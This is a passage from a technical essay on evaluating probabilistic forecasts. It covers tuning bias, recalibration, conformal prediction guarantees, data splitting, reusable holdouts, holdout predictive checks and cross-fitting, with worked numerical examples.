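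Correcting for this bias often isn't worth the trouble. An analyst who only wants to pick a setting needs just the ranking, and Schneider and colleagues note that the absolute value of the validation error does not matter for that. An analyst with a separate test set can use it to evaluate the chosen setting. With a few similar settings and plenty of data, the bias may be too small to matter. In the table above, it is 0.004 for five settings with correlation 0.9. Extra splits can also make the models worse. Schneider and colleagues report that this happened when Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 data sets and held out additional data to select the final setting.

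These points matter little when the data set is small, the search was long, and the selected model's own cross-validated score is used as the evidence that it is calibrated. An engineer who can run only 40 simulations is usually in this position.

### Recalibration is tuning too

The analyst also uses data to choose a recalibration map, and some maps have many parameters. In histogram binning, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst sorts the cases into bins by forecast probability and replaces every forecast in a bin with the share of cases in that bin where the event occurred. The calibration error measured on the same cases and bins is then zero by construction, because each forecast equals the observed frequency in its bin.

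Suppose each bin holds 20 cases and the true event rate in every bin is 1/2. The observed share misses 1/2 by 0.088 on average, so the real calibration error is about 0.09. With 1,000 cases per bin it would be 0.013. (Binning has guarantees that need no split, but they limit the real error and do not make the zero informative.)

A proper score can also mislead when it is computed on the data used to build the forecasts. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated here, with an average squared error of 0.25. The binned forecasts have an average squared error of 0.2375 on the data used to build them and 0.2625 on new cases. Binning therefore appears to reduce the error by 0.0125 relative to the constant forecast, but it increases the error by the same amount on new cases.

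The same happens with real-valued outcomes. If an analyst builds Wessel and Allen's recalibration map T, described earlier, from 40 distinct PIT values and then applies it to the same values, they become 1/40, 2/40, …, 1, and their KS distance from uniform is 0.025. On new cases, the KS distance averages about 0.13.

*Data Usage with Postprocessing*, a web document on dividing data among the stages of a model, treats recalibration as a second round of fitting that needs its own data. Its example is a deliberately poor regression model, a boosted ensemble of only five trees trained on 6,004 cases. The predictions correlated strongly with the outcomes but covered too narrow a range, which a straight line could correct. The analysts estimated this line from cross-validated predictions on the training data. The document calls this "double dipping" because the same data had already been used to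 fit the model. On 2,004 validation cases, the correction cut the typical error from 4.71 to 2.68 minutes.

Reusing the data did little harm in this case. The estimated line had a slope of 2.48 and an intercept of −38.7, compared with 2.49 and −39.2 when the analysts fitted it directly to the validation data. With only two parameters and 6,004 cases, chance has little effect on the fit, unlike in a histogram with 20 cases per bin.

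When the model also needs tuning, *Data Usage with Postprocessing* recommends fitting both the model and the recalibration map inside each fold. With 80 cases and five folds, the analyst sets aside 16 cases, fits the model on 48 others, and fits the recalibration map to the model's predictions on the remaining 16. The analyst then scores the recalibrated forecasts on the 16 cases set aside for scoring.

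### Why tuning breaks the conformal guarantee

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't require the model to be right, but it does require exchangeability. Tuning the model on the observed points breaks that exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In the full conformal method for a Gaussian process, the engineer adds the new input, with a candidate output, to the n observed runs. The engineer then leaves out each of the n + 1 cases in turn and scores it by how badly the others predict it. The guarantee requires this calculation to treat all n + 1 cases alike. Choosing hyperparameters by maximum likelihood on only the n observed runs violates this condition, because swapping the new case with an observed run would change the hyperparameters and hence the scores. Pion and Vazquez conclude that the exact guarantee no longer holds.

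They give two repairs. The engineer can choose the hyperparameters on a separate subset of the runs and apply the conformal method to the rest, or choose them again for each augmented data set with each case left out in turn, so that the new case is treated like all the others. The second repair uses every run but takes a lot of computing. With 40 runs and a grid of 100 candidate outputs, a single new input requires 4,100 rounds of hyperparameter selection. The simple formula that otherwise gives the conformal forecast directly also no longer applies.

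Split conformal prediction has the same weakness if the analyst tunes on the calibration points. Suppose there are 100 calibration points, a 90% target and 20 independent candidate scores with the same distribution. Each candidate's coverage follows the Beta(91, 10) distribution, as before. An analyst who wants short intervals chooses the candidate with the lowest threshold. Because the scores have the same distribution, that candidate also has the lowest coverage, which averages about 84%. With 1,000 calibration points, it averages about 88%.

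*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the same tendency to undercover when an analyst fits the parameters of a prediction set to the calibration data, and restores validity by recalibrating on an independent split. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) generalize this approach in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation*. The analyst fits the model on training data, searches for the most efficient score on tuning data, discards the threshold found there, and computes a new one on untouched calibration data. Training-averaged coverage then reaches the target even if the search included infinitely many candidates, although an unlucky search can make the intervals wider than necessary.

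Wu and colleagues compare separate splits with methods that search and calibrate on the same data and add a safety margin. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, separate splits reduced the average prediction set from 26.5 to 25.3 labels, and on a diabetes data set they reduced the average interval width from 2.10 to 1.91. However, the margin gives a stronger guarantee, that coverage will reach the target with high probability for the calibration set actually drawn, so an analyst who will use only one fitted model may prefer it.

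### How large is the tuning bias?

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured what analysts lose by skipping the extra split. They define the coverage gap as the absolute difference between the target and actual coverage, averaged over data sets, and

tuning bias = coverage gap with the same data − coverage gap with separate data

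where "same" and "separate" refer to the data for tuning and for calibration.

Their first experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with a standard network, a 90% target and 1,000 calibration images. Five of the seven tuning methods they tried showed no large bias, including temperature scaling, which divides all the network's outputs by a single number. The exceptions were vector scaling and ConfTr. Vector scaling multiplies and shifts the network's output for each class separately, which takes 200 parameters for 100 classes. ConfTr, in the version tested, trains an additional layer of the network to make the prediction sets smaller.

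A later comparison used 2,500 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

| Tuning method | Tuning bias, CIFAR-100 | Tuning bias, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| Vector scaling | 1.13% | 6.63% |
| ConfTr, class order preserved | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| ConfTr, unrestricted | 5.5% | 21.3% |

The ConfTr results show that the bias depends on more than the number of parameters. It almost vanished when Zeng and colleagues required the extra layer to keep the network's ranking of the classes for each image.

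Some tuning is harmless because the order of the scores alone determines which cases fall below a conformal threshold. If tuning changes the scores but not their order across cases, the threshold moves with them and the same cases fall below it. Zeng and colleagues prove that temperature scaling with two classes has zero tuning bias for this reason. With more classes, temperature scaling can reorder some cases, but the measured bias was still tiny.

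To study how the bias depends on size, they returned to vector scaling on ImageNet and froze between 0% and 40% of its 2,000 parameters, repeating each experiment 30 times. With 6,000 calibration images, the bias was more than 50% larger when all the parameters were free than when 40% were frozen. When all were free, the bias fell by about half as the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images.

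Zeng and colleagues also derive upper bounds. For each setting, they consider the KS distance between the calibration scores and the true distribution of scores. The tuning bias is at most the expected value of the largest such distance over all settings. With M candidate settings and n calibration points, this gives

tuning bias ≤ √(log(2M)/(2n)) + 1/√(2n log(2M))

For 20 candidates and 100 data points, the bound is 17 percentage points. The bias was about 6 percentage points in the calculation above, where the candidates were independent and the analyst deliberately took the lowest threshold. With 1,000 data points, the bound is 5.5 percentage points and the bias about 2. So the bound holds but is well above the actual bias, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose.

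For d continuous parameters, they give the bound C√((d + 1)/n), where C is an unspecified constant. They present it as valid for any bounded score that varies continuously with the parameters, but it can fail with just one parameter. Let r be the absolute error of a forecast and let the score be sin(λr), with λ chosen to make the threshold as low as possible. For practically any finite set of errors, some enormous λ puts every calibration score, and therefore the threshold, below −0.99. Only about 4.5% of new cases score that low, so coverage is under 5% instead of 90%, and a larger calibration set does not help. Nobody would use this score, but it shows that the parameter count is a rule of thumb for ordinary tuning methods and guarantees nothing without further conditions on the score.

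The rule of thumb works well for kernel-based conformal prediction. In *SpeedCP*, Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025) let the threshold vary smoothly with the input, which requires choosing a kernel bandwidth and a penalty. Their method formally reserves separate data for this, but in their experiments they tuned both on the calibration set to save data. Using simulated data with 300 calibration points, they compared this shortcut with tuning on one half and calibrating on the other. Coverage and prediction set size were similar, and coverage was, if anything, slightly higher with full reuse.

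A further test by Liu and colleagues suggests why. Coverage was close to 90% for all 25 pairs of bandwidth and penalty they tried, although the size of the prediction sets varied. If every available setting has about the right coverage, choosing among them cannot harm coverage much.

### Reusing calibration data stage after stage

Some decisions need several thresholds in a row. For example, a company with a chain of warehouses sets a stock level at the first warehouse, then sets the level at the next one for the demand scenarios that the first can handle. In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the calibration cases that pass one stage are reused in the next.

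Even with scores fixed in advance, reusing the calibration data can slightly break the guarantee. In one example, each case is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are 40 calibration cases. The first stage should pass the lower half of all new cases, and the second should pass the higher half of those, so the target for passing both is 1/4. The conformal rule sets the first threshold at the 21st smallest calibration value and keeps the 21 cases at or below it. It sets the second threshold at the 11th smallest of these. A new case is equally likely to land in any of the 41 gaps formed by the calibration values, and it passes both stages if it lands in one of the 10 gaps between the 11th and 21st values. The probability of passing both is therefore 10/41, slightly less than 1/4.

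The error comes from the case that set the first threshold. It always survives the first stage because it lies exactly on that threshold, while a new case is not guaranteed to survive. Dropping the threshold-setting case before the second stage leaves 20 cases and moves the second threshold down to the 10th value, so the probability rises to 11/41. Yang and colleagues prove that this stricter rule is always valid for fixed scores with continuous distributions. The error it removes is small, of order 1/n.

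The loss can be much larger if the analyst refits the score between stages using earlier calibration cases. A flexible score can give all the reused cases unusually low values, so they fill the lowest ranks and say nothing about new cases. With u reused cases, f fresh ones and the threshold at rank r, the worst possible coverage is

(r − u)/(f + 1)

or zero if u exceeds r. Take 50 reused cases, 49 fresh ones and a 90% target. The usual rule sets the threshold at rank 90, and coverage can be as low as 40/50, or 80%. Rank 95 would restore 90% in the worst case. If all the cases are reused, only an infinite threshold is safe. These are limits for the most harmful scores possible, and an ordinary refit may lose much less.

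Yang and colleagues instead give each stage its own fresh calibration cases, which restores the guarantee no matter how the analyst refits the scores. In a simulated three-stage chain, 81.98% of new cases passed all three stages, against a target of 81.82%. But the total number of cases needed is the sum of what each stage needs, while with fixed scores one set can serve every stage. A compromise is to reuse cases while the scores stay fixed and use fresh ones only after a refit.

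## How do a separate test set and sample splitting help, and what do they cost?

Using fresh cases for calibration keeps chance patterns in the data for one stage from affecting the next, and fresh test cases protect the final check in the same way. If the test cases come from the design measure μ and weren't used in fitting, tuning or recalibration, the evaluator can use them to measure the post-data calibration of the finished forecasts. The evaluator can also work out in advance how precise the result will be.

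### Why fresh inputs measure the right thing

Suppose an engineer has finished building a forecast F_D from the data D, and then runs the simulation f at m new inputs X₁, …, Xₘ, drawn independently from μ. The PIT values are

uⱼ = F_D(f(Xⱼ) | Xⱼ)

With D held fixed, F_D and f are fixed functions, so uⱼ depends only on Xⱼ. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so the PIT values are too. Their distribution function is

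G(u) = μ({x : F_D(f(x) | x) ≤ u})

Post-data, design-marginal calibration means that G(u) = u for every u. The engineer is therefore sampling from the very distribution that the check is about. (If outcomes are noisy, the pair of input and outcome takes the place of the input, and the argument is the same.)

Test coverage is an average of m independent indicators, each with mean c(D), so it converges to c(D) as m grows. The mean score converges to its average over μ in the same way, as long as that average is finite. For the KS distance, Pion and Vazquez use the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem. Let Gₘ(u) be the share of the m PIT values at or below u. The theorem states that the largest gap between Gₘ and G tends to zero. For every u, |Gₘ(u) − u| and |G(u) − u| differ by at most |Gₘ(u) − G(u)|, so

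|measured KS − true KS| ≤ max over u of |Gₘ(u) − G(u)| → 0

This proof doesn't require a good kernel or a smooth function. Its first step fails with reused data, because if X₁ were also a training input, changing it would change F_D, and the PIT value would no longer be a fixed function of X₁. Leave-one-out PIT values are not independent draws from G either.

### How many test points are enough?

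The standard error of measured coverage is √(c(1 − c)/m), where c is the true coverage. For the whole PIT distribution, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives

P(max over u of |Gₘ(u) − G(u)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% band of ± √(ln 40/(2m)) around the measured distribution.

| Test points | Standard error of 90% coverage | 95% band for the PIT distribution | Average KS distance under perfect calibration |
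|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±0.136 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | ±0.043 | 0.027 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 points | ±0.021 | 0.014 |

The last column matters because a KS distance cannot be negative, so chance alone makes it positive even when the forecast is calibrated. A measured distance of 0.08 could easily arise by chance with 100 test points, but it is clear evidence of miscalibration with 4,000. For coverage, the difference between 87% and 90% equals two standard errors at about 400 test points.

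Comparing two forecasts on the same test points is more precise than comparing them on different ones. Suppose outcomes are standard normal, one forecast has the correct standard deviation of 1, and the other has 1.2. Their log scores differ by 0.03 on average. With 100 shared test points, the standard error of the difference is 0.02, compared with 0.09 for two separate sets of 100.

### Dividing one data set into four parts

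In their conference slides, Pion and Vazquez describe an independent test set as the ideal situation and then remark that in practice there is none. The engineer has to take one out of the existing data. With 1,000 cases, a reasonable division is 600 for fitting, 150 for tuning, 150 for recalibration and 100 for testing:

1. Set the test cases aside before examining any outcomes.
2. Fit every candidate model on the fitting cases. Any preparation that learns from the data, such as selecting predictors or filling in missing values, belongs in this step.
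3. Choose among the candidates on the tuning cases.
4. Estimate the recalibration map on the recalibration cases, and leave the model alone afterwards.
5. Compute coverage, PIT values and scores on the test cases once.

Analysts often overlook the preparation in step 2. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe a simulation by Freedman in which the outcome was unrelated to every predictor. Selecting the predictors that looked significant and then running a regression on the same data still produced apparently significant relationships.

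The analyst may refit the chosen model on the fitting and tuning cases together, but must do so before step 4, because a recalibration map corrects the errors of one particular model. Pion and Vazquez describe a method by Capone and colleagues that separates the steps this way. One Gaussian process supplies the mean, and a second supplies the quantiles, with hyperparameters tuned on held-out data to reach the target coverage.

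With the same proportions, an engineer with 40 runs would have only four for testing. Measured coverage could then only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

### Test inputs that do not follow μ

If the test inputs come from a known density ν instead of μ, the evaluator can weight each one by w(x) = μ(x)/ν(x), the ratio of the two densities:

weighted coverage = Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) 1{yⱼ ∈ C(Xⱼ)} / Σⱼ w(Xⱼ)

The earlier intervals contain the true curve from 0 to 0.9 and miss it from 0.9 to 1. If the test inputs are uniform but future inputs will have density 2x, unweighted coverage converges to 90%, while weighting each test point by 2x brings it to the correct 81%. The weighted estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 test points, compared with 1.2 if the inputs had come from the right density. Weighting cannot correct for a region where the test set has no points.

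Pion and Vazquez suggest such weights for engineers who choose each run based on earlier ones, for example when searching for the best design. The runs then cluster around promising inputs, and the weights convert their distribution back to μ. This is harder than in the example because an adaptive search has no fixed density ν to put in the formula, so the engineer has to estimate one.

An engineer can also choose the test inputs instead of drawing them at random. For a simulation with one input, an even grid of 100 points would estimate the coverage in the example to within one percentage point, while 100 random points give a standard error of three percentage points. But the binomial formula doesn't describe the error of a grid estimate, and the grid can line up with the training runs. In the earlier example with f(x) = 1.5x² and runs at x = 1, 2, …, 20, a test at the midpoints between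 runs would evaluate the forecasts only where they are worst. Every PIT value would be 0.23 and the KS distance would be 0.77, compared with 0.54 over uniformly distributed inputs.

### Patients, dates and places

Random splits can also leak information when cases come in groups. Suppose a data set has ten readings per patient, and each reading is the sum of a patient effect and independent noise, both with variance 1. If the analyst holds out 10% of the readings at random, a typical test reading has nine others from the same patient in the training data. The model can therefore estimate that patient's effect well, and its forecast errors have a variance of 1.1, compared with 2 for a new patient. If the analyst sets the interval width to get 90% coverage on the random split, the intervals will cover only 78% of readings from new patients.

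Whether this is a mistake depends on the intended use. If the model will forecast the next reading of patients it already knows, the random split imitates the task well. If it will be used for new patients, the analyst has to hold out whole patients. Li and Huggins draw a similar distinction for checks of Bayesian models. Holding out some observations from every group tests the model of individual observations, and holding out whole groups tests the model of how groups differ. (Their later advice on more elaborate splits reverses this pairing without explanation.)

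Grouping also reduces precision. With 1,000 test readings from 100 patients and a correlation of 0.3 between misses for the same patient, the standard error of 90% coverage is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if the readings were independent.

If time-ordered data are split at random, the model can use data from Tuesday and Thursday to forecast Wednesday. Li and Huggins consider interleaved splits suitable for short-term prediction or for describing a fixed data set, but recommend holding out the end of the series for longer-term forecasts. Tesso and Vehtari describe a sequential version, long used in weather and economic forecasting, that forecasts each date using only earlier data. This prevents any outcome from influencing its own forecast, but the model being scored changes from date to date.

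Makers of environmental maps disagree about how to test them. A typical map might predict soil carbon across a region from field samples that cluster near roads. Advocates of spatial cross-validation leave out entire blocks of land at a time, arguing that random folds mostly test whether the model can copy a neighbouring sample. Critics reply that map users benefit from nearby samples too, so leaving out blocks makes the test harder than the real task. They recommend a probability sample, in which the evaluator draws new test locations at random with known probabilities. The estimate is then unbiased however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other, for the same reason that fresh inputs from μ work for a simulation.

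A small calculation supports both complaints. Ten pairs of boreholes lie along a 100-kilometre ring road, with 10 km between pairs and 100 m between the two boreholes in a pair. The forecast for any place is the value at the nearest borehole, with an interval of the same width everywhere. The difference in value between two places d km apart is normally distributed with variance d.

| Check | Mean squared error | Coverage of the whole road by intervals set to 90% in this check |
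|---|---|---|
| Leave out one borehole | 0.1 | 33% |
| Leave out a pair | 9.9 | 99.6% |
| Random new locations | 2.5 | 90% |

The case for probability sampling is stronger when the goal is to estimate a map's accuracy over the region it covers. But new field samples are expensive, and many maps rely on old data that nobody can supplement. A random sample of one region also cannot show how well the model will do in another, where the nearest data may be far away. Leaving out blocks imitates that situation more closely.

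### Consulting the same test set again and again

A test set is independent of the forecasts only until its results influence them. Suppose 1,000 test cases have yes-or-no outcomes that are as unpredictable as coin flips, and an analyst submits 101 sets of random guesses. The best set will be right in about 54% of cases. An analyst who sees all 101 scores can get a higher score by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote. Each set is now right in slightly more than half of these cases, and the majority vote is right in about 60% of them, but it is right in only 50% of new cases.

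Dwork and colleagues stress this difference between a fixed list of models and an adaptive search, in which each choice depends on earlier test results. For a fixed list, a standard correction for multiple comparisons is enough. With 100 models, about 1,700 test cases give a 95% probability that every model's measured coverage is within five percentage points of its true coverage. The correction does not apply to the majority vote, because the analyst designed that vote after seeing the scores.

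Their remedy, a "reusable holdout" called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits any quantity between 0 and 1 that can be averaged over cases, such as whether an interval contains the outcome. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the training average.
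3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus noise, and reduce a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

When the training result is about right, the analyst learns only that it is about right. When it is wrong, the noise hides the contribution of individual cases, as in differential privacy. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the training results are wrong.

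That condition fails in Gaussian-process interpolation, where training coverage is always 100%, so nearly every question about a 90% interval would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem also holds if the first estimate comes from another source, so an engineer could submit leave-one-out coverage instead.

The theorem's constants are also very large. Taken literally, it requires about 17 million held-out cases to answer 100 questions to within five points, with 95% probability and a budget of three corrections. The algorithm may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

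Pass-or-fail answers take far fewer held-out cases to guarantee. In a second algorithm, SparseValidate, the analyst learns only whether each model passes a stated test, and the process ends after a set number of failures. With 100 questions and at most three failures, only 166,751 sequences of answers are possible. With a correction for every model the analyst could have submitted after any of these sequences, the same five-point accuracy requires about 4,100 held-out cases.

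### What splitting cost in the Hartmann6 experiment

Choosing hyperparameters on the runs used for prediction breaks the exchangeability behind the conformal guarantee, and splitting the runs between the two tasks restores it. Pion and Vazquez measured how splitting affects the forecasts on Hartmann6, a standard test function with six inputs, where hyperparameter selection is unstable when there are few runs. They used the conformal method that builds its forecasts from the ranks of LOO errors. Some forecasts used all the runs for both tasks. Others used 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs to choose the hyperparameters and only the rest for prediction. As a benchmark, they also chose hyperparameters using 60 separate runs and used all the original runs for prediction. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, each with 4,000 independent test points. "Error" is the root mean squared error.

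| Runs used to choose hyperparameters | KS, 30 runs | Error, 30 runs | KS, 60 runs | Error, 60 runs | KS, 120 runs | Error, 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, reused for prediction | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 60 separate runs | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

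Reusing the runs gave a smaller error than any split at every sample size. Only the half split was as well calibrated as reuse, but its error was 2 to 3.5 times as large.

With 120 runs, the half split has a larger error than the 80% split (0.48 against 0.33), even though it leaves more runs for prediction (60 against 24). Pion and Vazquez attribute the larger errors to having fewer points for prediction, which therefore can't explain the half split's result. Having too few runs to choose hyperparameters doesn't explain it either, because the 20% split has even fewer and a smaller error. A few very bad fits could have dominated the average, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

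With separate hyperparameter data, average coverage matched the stated levels, as the theory predicts. Coverage was worse with reused data, especially for small designs, but splitting made almost no difference from about 120 runs on. Pion and Vazquez therefore reused the runs in their other experiments. Even the benchmark had a KS distance of 0.07 with 120 runs, about five times what perfect calibration would give with 4,000 test points. This is consistent with a guarantee that averages over training sets.

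### A smaller model and an uncertain verdict

Hartmann6 is a formula, so 4,000 test points cost almost nothing. When each outcome is expensive, every test case is one that the model cannot learn from. The earlier regression with 20 coefficients shows the trade-off for a data set of 50 cases with normally distributed predictors:

| Cases held out for testing | Expected squared error of the fitted model | Standard error of 90% coverage |
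|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69σ² | – |
| 5 | 1.83σ² | 13 points |
| 10 | 2.05σ² | 9 points |
| 25 | 6.00σ² | 6 points |

The test score measures the model fitted on the remaining cases. Analysts often refit on all 50 cases afterwards and report the earlier score. The refitted model is usually better, so the score tends to understate its performance, but nobody has tested the refitted model. An analyst who needs a direct evaluation has to use the model fitted on fewer cases.

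A different random split may also lead to a different conclusion. If the intervals have a true coverage of 90%, the coverage measured on ten independent test cases will be 100% about 35% of the time and 80% or less about 26% of the time. In practice, results vary even more because each split also produces a different fitted model. An analyst who tries several splits and reports the most favourable one is tuning again. Averaging over splits chosen in advance avoids this, but the result no longer describes a single fitted model.

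### Checking Bayesian models on held-out data

Splitting also repairs the posterior predictive check, which uses the data twice. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, and Li and Huggins arrived independently at the same procedure. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data, y_obs, simulates replications of the other part, y_new, and computes

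p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

Both papers prove that if the model is correct and the statistic T is approximately normal in large samples, this p-value is uniform in the limit.

In the earlier example with normal data and an assumed variance σ², the ordinary check of the sample mean gave p = 1/2 for every data set. If we instead split the data into halves of n observations each, the model predicts that the two sample means differ by a normal amount with variance 2σ²/n. If the assumed variance is right, the p-value for this difference is exactly uniform. If the real variance is 100 times the assumed one, the difference is typically ten times too large, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the model about 84% of the time.

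The 84% rejection rate does not increase with more data, because the real and predicted differences shrink at the same rate. If the real variance is a quarter of the assumed one, the test almost never rejects. Li and Huggins prove more generally that the chance of rejection tends to 100% if the fitted model gets the long-run mean of the statistic wrong, and that it otherwise settles at a level that depends on how much the model understates the variability.

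Moran and colleagues compared the checks on several models. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, they weakened the prior until the model overfitted. The ordinary p-values stayed near 1/2, while the held-out ones fell towards zero. They also fitted a linear factor model, which explains many variables by a few hidden ones, to data with nonlinear relationships. The held-out check rejected this model 63.2% of the time and the ordinary check 12.6%. (The held-out p-values were not exactly uniform for a correct factor model, so these rates are not an exact comparison at a 5% level.)

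A split can also reduce power. Tesso and Vehtari warn that it leaves much less data for the posterior, and Moran and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The loss of power shows up when the ordinary check already works, as it does for the sample variance in the normal example. If the real variance is 1.5 times the assumed one, a one-sided check at the 5% level detects this 89% of the time with all 100 observations, but 67% of the time with only 50 held-out observations. A split also can't be used with a statistic that needs all the observations at once.

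For large data sets, Li and Huggins propose a "divided" check. The analyst cuts the data into k parts, splits each part in two, computes a p-value for each part and applies a KS test to the k p-values. A variance that is too small or too large makes the p-values non-uniform, so the power tends to 100% in both cases. In simulations, they fitted a Poisson model to counts with 201 times the variance the model allows and used the sample mean as the statistic. The ordinary check almost never rejected the model, and the single split rejected it about 90% of the time at every sample size. The power of the divided check approached 100% as the data grew.

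The number of parts has to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of observations, or the divided check rejects correct models too often. Li and Huggins suggest raising the number of observations to a power just below one half, which for 5,000 observations gives about 65 parts of 77 observations each. Each part should be split evenly between fitting and checking. When they used 10% or 90% of each part for fitting, the check still rejected correct models at the wrong rate with 5,000 observations.

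## How does cross-fitting use every data point, and what does it measure?

With a single split, the test cases are never used to build the model. Cross-fitting builds several models, holding out different cases each time, so each case is used to build most of the models and to test one built without it. But no model is tested on all the data, and the result describes the models collectively.

### The algorithm

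The analyst divides the n cases at random into K folds of equal size, usually five or ten. (If the forecasts are meant for new patients, each patient's cases stay together in one fold.) Then, for each fold k:

1. Set fold k aside.
2. Using only the other folds, select predictors, tune the hyperparameters, fit the model and estimate any recalibration map.
3. Forecast the cases in fold k and record their scores, coverage and PIT values.

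After K rounds every case has been forecast once, and the analyst averages the scores.

Suppose an engineer splits 40 simulation runs into five folds of eight. In each round, the engineer chooses a length scale by maximum likelihood on 32 runs, conditions the Gaussian process on them, and builds a recalibration map from their leave-one-out errors. Using the same 32 runs for all three steps may well make the forecasts worse, but the evaluation on the other eight runs is still valid because none of the steps used them.

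Cross-fitting repeats the whole pipeline K times, including the choice of length scale and recalibration map, so that no forecast is tested on an output that helped to shape it. A common shortcut is to make both choices on all 40 runs and cross-validate only the final fit, but then every forecast is tested on an output that influenced it. If tuning is the only step besides fitting, cross-fitting is the same as nested cross-validation.

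### From estimating effects to scoring forecasts

Statisticians first rotated samples to estimate properties of a population. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, trace related ideas to Hájek in 1962 and Schick in 1986. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, trace the development from Schick to double machine learning. Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced double machine learning in 2018, and it made cross-fitting widely known.

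Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025) restate that algorithm in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*. To estimate the average effect of a treatment that doctors did not assign at random, an analyst needs each patient's propensity score, which is the probability of being treated given the patient's characteristics, and usually a forecast of the outcome. For each fold, the analyst fits flexible models on the other folds and uses them to estimate both quantities for the patients in that fold. The analyst then averages one equation over all the folds and solves it for the treatment effect.

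In that setting, the models serve only to estimate the treatment effect, which is the same number whichever models the analyst fits. The theory therefore requires the models to approach the truth fast enough, typically with errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Forecast evaluation scores the fitted models themselves, so a bad model gets a bad score. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, uses this difference to avoid any requirement on how fast the models converge.

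### What the averaged score estimates

Let F₋ₖ be the forecast built without fold k. Its post-data score is its expected score on a new case, with the data held fixed:

θₖ = E[S(F₋ₖ(· | X), Y) | D]

Let θ̂ₖ be the average score of F₋ₖ on fold k. Given the other folds, F₋ₖ is fixed and the cases in fold k are fresh draws, so the expected value of θ̂ₖ is θₖ. Write θ̂ and θ̄ for the averages of the θ̂ₖ and the θₖ over the folds. Then

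E[θ̂ − θ̄] = 0

The cross-fitted score is thus an unbiased estimate of θ̄, the mean post-data score of the K fold models. The same argument applies to coverage, which is also an average over cases. θ̄ changes from one data set to the next, and "unbiased" means that the difference between the estimate and θ̄ averages to zero over data sets.

This is not the score of a model refitted to everything. The refit learns from more cases, so it is usually more accurate.

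The ten measurements of one quantity show what else separates the two targets. Put five measurements in each of two folds, forecast each fold by the mean of the other, and let a and b be the errors of the two fold means. The refit uses the overall mean, whose error is d = (a + b)/2. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared errors on a new measurement are

refit: 1 + d²

average of the two fold models: 1 + d² + (a − b)²/4

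The cross-fitted score equals W + (a − b)², where W is the average squared deviation of the measurements from their own fold's mean. Over data sets, the score averages 1.2, the same as its target, and its correlation with that target is 0.58. Its correlation with the refit's error is zero, because W and a − b are both independent of d. The score reflects how much the fold models disagree but not the error they share, which is the only error the refit has.

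### The pooling trap

Averaging is harmless for scores but can mislead for PIT values. Suppose the outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the fold models forecast a uniform distribution from 0 to 2, and the other half forecast one from −1 to 1. For an outcome y, the first forecast gives a PIT value of y/2, which is uniform on 0 to 1/2, and the second gives (1 + y)/2, which is uniform on 1/2 to 1. Pooled across equal-sized folds, the PIT values are uniform on 0 to 1, as they would be for calibrated forecasts, even though every model is miscalibrated.

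When pooled, they fill the whole range evenly, and in a large sample the KS distance is close to zero. Yet each model has a KS distance of 0.5, because every outcome falls on the same side of the model's median. Central intervals don't reveal the problem either, because each model's 90% interval still contains 90% of outcomes, leaving out 10% at one end and none at the other.

Pooling can hide miscalibration of this kind but cannot create it. If Gₖ is the distribution function of the PIT values that model k would give on new cases, then at every u

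|(1/K) Σₖ Gₖ(u) − u| ≤ (1/K) Σₖ |Gₖ(u) − u|

so the KS distance of the pooled distribution is at most the average KS distance of the fold models.

Milder versions can easily arise with few data. If one fold happens to contain high outcomes, the outcomes in the remaining data are lower than usual, so the model fitted to them forecasts too low for that fold. For folds with low outcomes, the model forecasts too high, and the errors offset each other when the folds are pooled.

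An evaluator can instead average the KS distances of the individual folds, but small folds make this noisy. With eight PIT values per fold, even calibrated models would give an average KS distance of about 0.29. Comparing each fold's mean PIT value with 0.5 is a simpler safeguard. If the models are calibrated, the mean of eight values has a standard deviation of 0.10, so the means of about 0.25 and 0.75 in this example would stand out.

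### When pooling is the right thing to do

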